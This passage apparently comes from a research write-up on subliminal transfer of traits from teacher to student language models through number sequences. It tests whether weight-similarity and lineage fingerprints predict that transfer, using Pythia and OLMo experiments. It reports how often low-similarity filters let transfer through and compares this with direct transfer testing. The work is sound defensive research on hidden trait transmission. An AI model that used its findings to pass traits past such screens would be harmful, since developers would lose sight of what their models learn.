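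r_final = r₁ × (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₃λ)…

The bracketed terms multiply to a single number, so the row gets shorter but keeps its direction. After 143,000 training steps, the cosine between each padding row and its step-1 version was above 0.999999997 in all three models.

A lineage test based on these rows would therefore show an almost perfect match but predict transfer poorly. The weight-seed models shared Pythia-160M's starting weights, text, data order and nominal training recipe, yet transfer among them and with Pythia-160M was substantially weaker than when teacher and student had the same base model.

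The likely cause is the gradient from the first step, which stayed in Adam's running averages of past gradients even though the learning rate was zero and no weights changed. In the weight-seed models, this gradient seems to have been computed on the random weights that the reset then discarded. The next update had a cosine of only 0.67 with Pythia-160M's, although identical weights and data should have given nearly 1. Tang and colleagues checked the explanation on the biases of the final normalization layer, where they could calculate the gradient exactly. Their predicted update had a cosine of 0.997 with the actual one.

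After that small disturbance, the models drifted apart until, by the end of training, their relative Frobenius distance from Pythia-160M was about as large as that of models trained on the text in a different order. The padding rows still showed where the weights had started, but not how far the other weights had moved. Overall distance tracked transfer better here, since it grew as transfer weakened.

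The Pythia-160M copy retrained on different hardware provides a partial check. Tang and colleagues split the work across 8 processors instead of the original 32, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up gradients and can cause rounding differences to accumulate over a long run. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models with different data orders. If weight distance tracks transfer, the copy should also be about as far from the original as the models with different data orders are, but the appendix doesn't give its distance.

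The agreement between distance and transfer therefore rests on three models that have the same fault and 160 million weights each, all compared with one original. It also covers only two distances. Transfer is strong at zero distance and weaker at one large distance, which would fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop as soon as the weights differ at all.

Pythia-160M and the PolyPythias are public, so a researcher could easily add data points by calculating PCS, ICS and SELF for every pair whose transfer is already known. The fitted relationship would have to predict transfer for models left out of the fit entirely, because different students of the same two models are not independent evidence about distance.

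### Two directions, one score

Except for relative Frobenius distance, a similarity score is the same whichever model is the teacher. Relative Frobenius distance changes slightly when the models swap places, but only because it is then divided by the size of a different matrix. MoTHer draws arrows from parent models to their children, but these don't indicate which model is the better teacher.

A symmetric similarity score is the same from model A to model B as from B to A, so any prediction based on it alone has a minimum error when transfer differs by direction. If transfer is x percentage points from A to B and y from B to A, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, (x + y)/2, which is off by |x − y|/2 in each direction. For example, if a preference rises by 10 points in one student and 2 in the other, the best prediction is 6, which is 4 points too low for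 the first and 4 too high for the second.

Tang and colleagues tested each Pythia pair in both directions, with the same ten ways of fine-tuning the teacher and the same 30 to 56 student settings. They found strong asymmetries between directions whether or not the models shared a random initialization or a data order. One case involved Pythia-160M, the hardware copy and another copy retrained with newer software, all with the same starting weights and data order. A preference for dogs transferred strongly from the newer-software copy to the other two models, but only weakly from either of them to it. Transfer was also strong from the hardware copy to Pythia-160M and weak in the other direction.

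OLMo models trained on the DCLM text collection passed a preference for elephants to those trained on Dolma, but transfer in the reverse direction was not statistically significant. The model trained on C4, the third collection, had the weakest transfer to its own copies. As a teacher of the other two, however, it did at least as well as the DCLM model and better than the Dolma model. Transfer to a model's own copies was therefore a poor guide to how well it taught other models.

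The asymmetry is not universal. For dogs, average gains did not differ significantly by direction between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, or between Pythia and OLMo. Differences were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs, and some of the smallest could be noise. The asymmetry can also reverse during student training. The hardware copy at first taught the newer-software copy better than the newer-software copy taught it, but the order reversed between 6,250 and 12,500 training steps.

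With soft labels, transfer between models of different sizes depended more on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to itself, but teachers with a billion weights or more had little effect on Pythia-160M students. Size ratio alone does not explain this, because the ratio between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B is about the same as between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, yet transfer between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B was about equal in both directions. Some of this transfer is probably open copying of the animal's name.

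Asymmetry can also mean that the most similar pair does not show the most transfer. When the newer-software copy wrote the numbers, students built on that same copy learned more at first, but students built on Pythia-160M and on the hardware copy overtook them later in training. The overtaken students had the highest possible similarity score, because their starting weights were identical to those of their teacher's base model. This happened in only 2 of 72 Pythia comparisons that used the same teachers and numbers for both kinds of student. In the other 70, and in all 15 OLMo comparisons, the student with the teacher's own base model stayed ahead at every point measured.

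### What a low score would let through

Suppose a similarity score was low for every pair of Pythia models that shared neither random initialization nor data order, and a developer accepted training data whenever the score was low. The developer would have accepted the data for all 26,879 students that Tang and colleagues trained in that group, but 5,010 of them (18.6%) beat every control, far more than luck would produce.

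Most of the missed transfer would be slight. The median gain among the 5,010 students was 0.8 percentage points. A quarter of them (about 4.7% of the whole group) gained more than 2.0 points, and about 250 (0.9% of the whole group) gained more than 9.4 points. The largest gain was 61.1 points.

These totals combine animals with different results. Dogs had the lowest share of students above every control, 14.4%, but the largest gains, with a median of 5.6 points and 5% of the successful students gaining more than 23.3. Pigs had the highest share, 21.9%, but a median gain of only 0.4 points. A developer would therefore rank these two preferences in opposite orders depending on whether they judged the filter by how often transfer occurred or by how large it was.

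The 18.6% does not mean that transfer is possible in 18.6% of model pairs. The group contains only four base models, which form 12 combinations of teacher and student. The number of students comes from

12 combinations × 4 animals × 10 teachers × 56 settings = 26,880

with one run missing. Each combination therefore contributes about 2,240 students. If transfer always worked in some combinations and never in others, slightly more than two of the 12 would be enough to produce all 5,010 successes. If every combination allowed transfer under some settings, the same total could arise with no safe pair at all.

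The two rates differed widely in the OLMo results. When teacher and student had different base models, 2,053 of 5,250 students (39%) beat every control, but Tang and colleagues found statistically significant transfer in 12 of the 15 combinations (80%). The significance test doesn't rule out transfer in the other three, because it can miss a small effect.

The chance that one developer's student will pick up a trait could be much higher or lower than 18.6%. The researchers deliberately varied the training settings, including some that worked badly, and chose animals that the models already tended to name, whereas a developer uses one recipe.

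The calculation so far assumes a score that separates the Pythia groups perfectly, but fingerprinting researchers aim for a different separation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* defines two models as related if they are identical or one was made by altering the other, and its method, TrFP, classified all 770 test pairs correctly by that definition. Two models that started from the same random weights but were trained on their text in different orders count as unrelated, because neither was made from the other.

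A filter that followed this definition perfectly would accept every Pythia pair in the experiment except those with the same base model. The accepted pairs would include 44,999 students, of which 11,697 (26%) beat every control. That percentage depends on how many students the researchers trained in each group, but with any mix, even a perfect test of descent would accept some pairs that pass on traits.

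### Measures of the teacher

A score computed from two base models also can't help choose between teachers made from the same base. All of these teachers get the same score, although they can pass on anywhere from almost none of the preference to nearly all of it. Scoring the fine-tuned teachers' weights instead would produce small differences, which might reflect how heavily each teacher was trained, but that would need its own test.

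Tang and colleagues tried five other predictors on their 102 teachers based on Pythia-160M, which had a preference for dogs. The simplest was the probability that the teacher named a dog on a set of preference prompts. They also measured how much worse the teacher had become at predicting ordinary text, how many numbers it wrote per list, and how much of the preference it passed to its own base model.

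The fifth predictor, steerability, takes more work to compute. For each teacher, the researchers calculated a steering vector from 1,024 number prompts, added it to the activations of the student's starting model, and recorded how much the probability of "dog" rose. The test can be run even when the student and teacher start from different models.

The table shows how much of the variation in student rankings each predictor explained by itself. Each range covers the results for three student models.

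| Predictor | Student shares teacher's base model | Same initialization, different data order | Weight-seed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own preference | 73.8% | 12.8% to 42.2% | 12.2% to 43.8% |
| Teacher's loss on ordinary text | 73.1% | 17.1% to 47.8% | 10.5% to 45.1% |
| Numbers per list | 76.5% | 17.7% to 49.4% | 12.5% to 47.7% |
| Steerability | 63.4% | 11.7% to 36.8% | 10.7% to 15.4% |
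| Transfer to the teacher's own base | not applicable | 16.1% to 37.9% | 10.7% to 31.4% |

The first four predictors all do much worse between related models, though part of the drop may come from random differences between students. The researchers trained only one student per teacher for each student model, and these differences matter more when transfer is weak.

The results also vary as much within each group of related models as between groups. The teacher's preference explained 42.2% of the variation for one model trained with a different data order and 12.8% for another. Those two models should be about equally close to the teacher's base, given their shared history, so a developer could not tell from a lineage label which model the teacher's preference is informative for.

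Steerability explained very little additional variation once the researchers had accounted for the teacher's own preference. It added 0.3 percentage points with a shared base model and between 0.1 and 2.9 points for the six related models. Measuring the preference requires only asking the teacher, so preference is the better measure for ranking teachers of one trait.

This is consistent with the 0.75 correlation between steering and transfer that Blank and colleagues found, because they compared different animals rather than several teachers that all preferred dogs.

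Teachers that wrote shorter number lists passed on more of the preference. List length would be a convenient predictor, because a developer can see it in the training data without access to either model's weights. But the link probably exists because the fine-tuning that gave these teachers the preference also taught them to stop early, so there is little reason to expect it with a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt.

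With soft labels, a stronger preference in the teacher also doesn't guarantee more transfer. In 13 combinations, a teacher built on another model worked better than one built on the student's own base, and in 5 of these the more effective teacher had the weaker preference for bears. In those five cases, the teacher's closeness to the student and the strength of its preference both predicted the wrong order.

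### Screening by similarity or testing directly

The best argument for using similarity as a first screen is that it requires no training runs and, for number sequences, identifies the pairs where the most transfer is expected, which are those that share a base model. A developer choosing among many models to generate training data could first compare their weights with those of the model being trained, then reject or most closely examine any that are nearly identical to it.

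This would sometimes reject harmless data, since some checkpoints and traits show little transfer even between identical models. That mistake does little harm if other data is available. Accepting data from a distant model is riskier because there is so little evidence for a safe cut-off.

A developer can test for transfer directly with a harmless trait by repeating the animal-preference experiment, using the supplier's model as teacher and the developer's own model as student. The test uses the training recipe and kind of data planned for the real training, so it measures transfer in the direction that matters and under the intended conditions.

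A transfer test with a harmless trait can also work without both sets of weights, which calculating PCS or SELF requires, because a system prompt can supply the trait through an ordinary interface if the supplier allows it.

The test's main drawback is the compute it needs, though controls need not double it. A control student has learned no particular preference, so the developer can ask the same one about every animal. With three animals, three teachers for each and five student seeds, the test needs 45 students and five controls, or 50 training runs. Searching for a suitable learning rate and amount of data adds more runs. This could be expensive for a large model, and comparing two files of weights would take far less compute.

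A harmless trait is a useful test only if its transfer helps predict the transfer of traits that worry the developer. The checkpoint experiments offer some evidence that it does. Each Pythia-160M checkpoint had fitted measures of how well it taught and learned preferences for dogs, cats, lions and pigs. Between animals, the teaching measures had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, and the learning measures had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

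The evidence from separately trained models is less reassuring, because the best teachers and students changed with the animal. Among Pythia models that shared only their data order, 27.6% of students with dog-loving teachers beat every control, compared with 5.4% of students with lion-loving teachers, which was not clearly above chance. A developer who tested only lions might have accepted data that could pass on a preference for dogs. Testing several harmless traits would reduce that risk, but all the traits in these experiments were simple preferences, and a harmful behaviour might transfer more easily or less easily than any of them.

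For soft-label training, weight similarity has little value even as a first screen, because students that shared their teacher's base model did not consistently pick up its traits more than other students did. The developer would do better to test for transfer directly, or to check which preferences are visible in the teacher's probabilities.

When sampled text carries as little meaning as number sequences, the choice depends on how much transfer the developer can tolerate. Fewer than 1% of Pythia students gained more than 9.4 points when the models shared neither initialization nor data order. If that rate held for larger models, a low score might be enough for someone who would accept a ten-point shift in a trivial preference, but it would not be enough for someone worried about dangerous advice. There, a rise of one percentage point could mean thousands of harmful answers across a million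 relevant requests.
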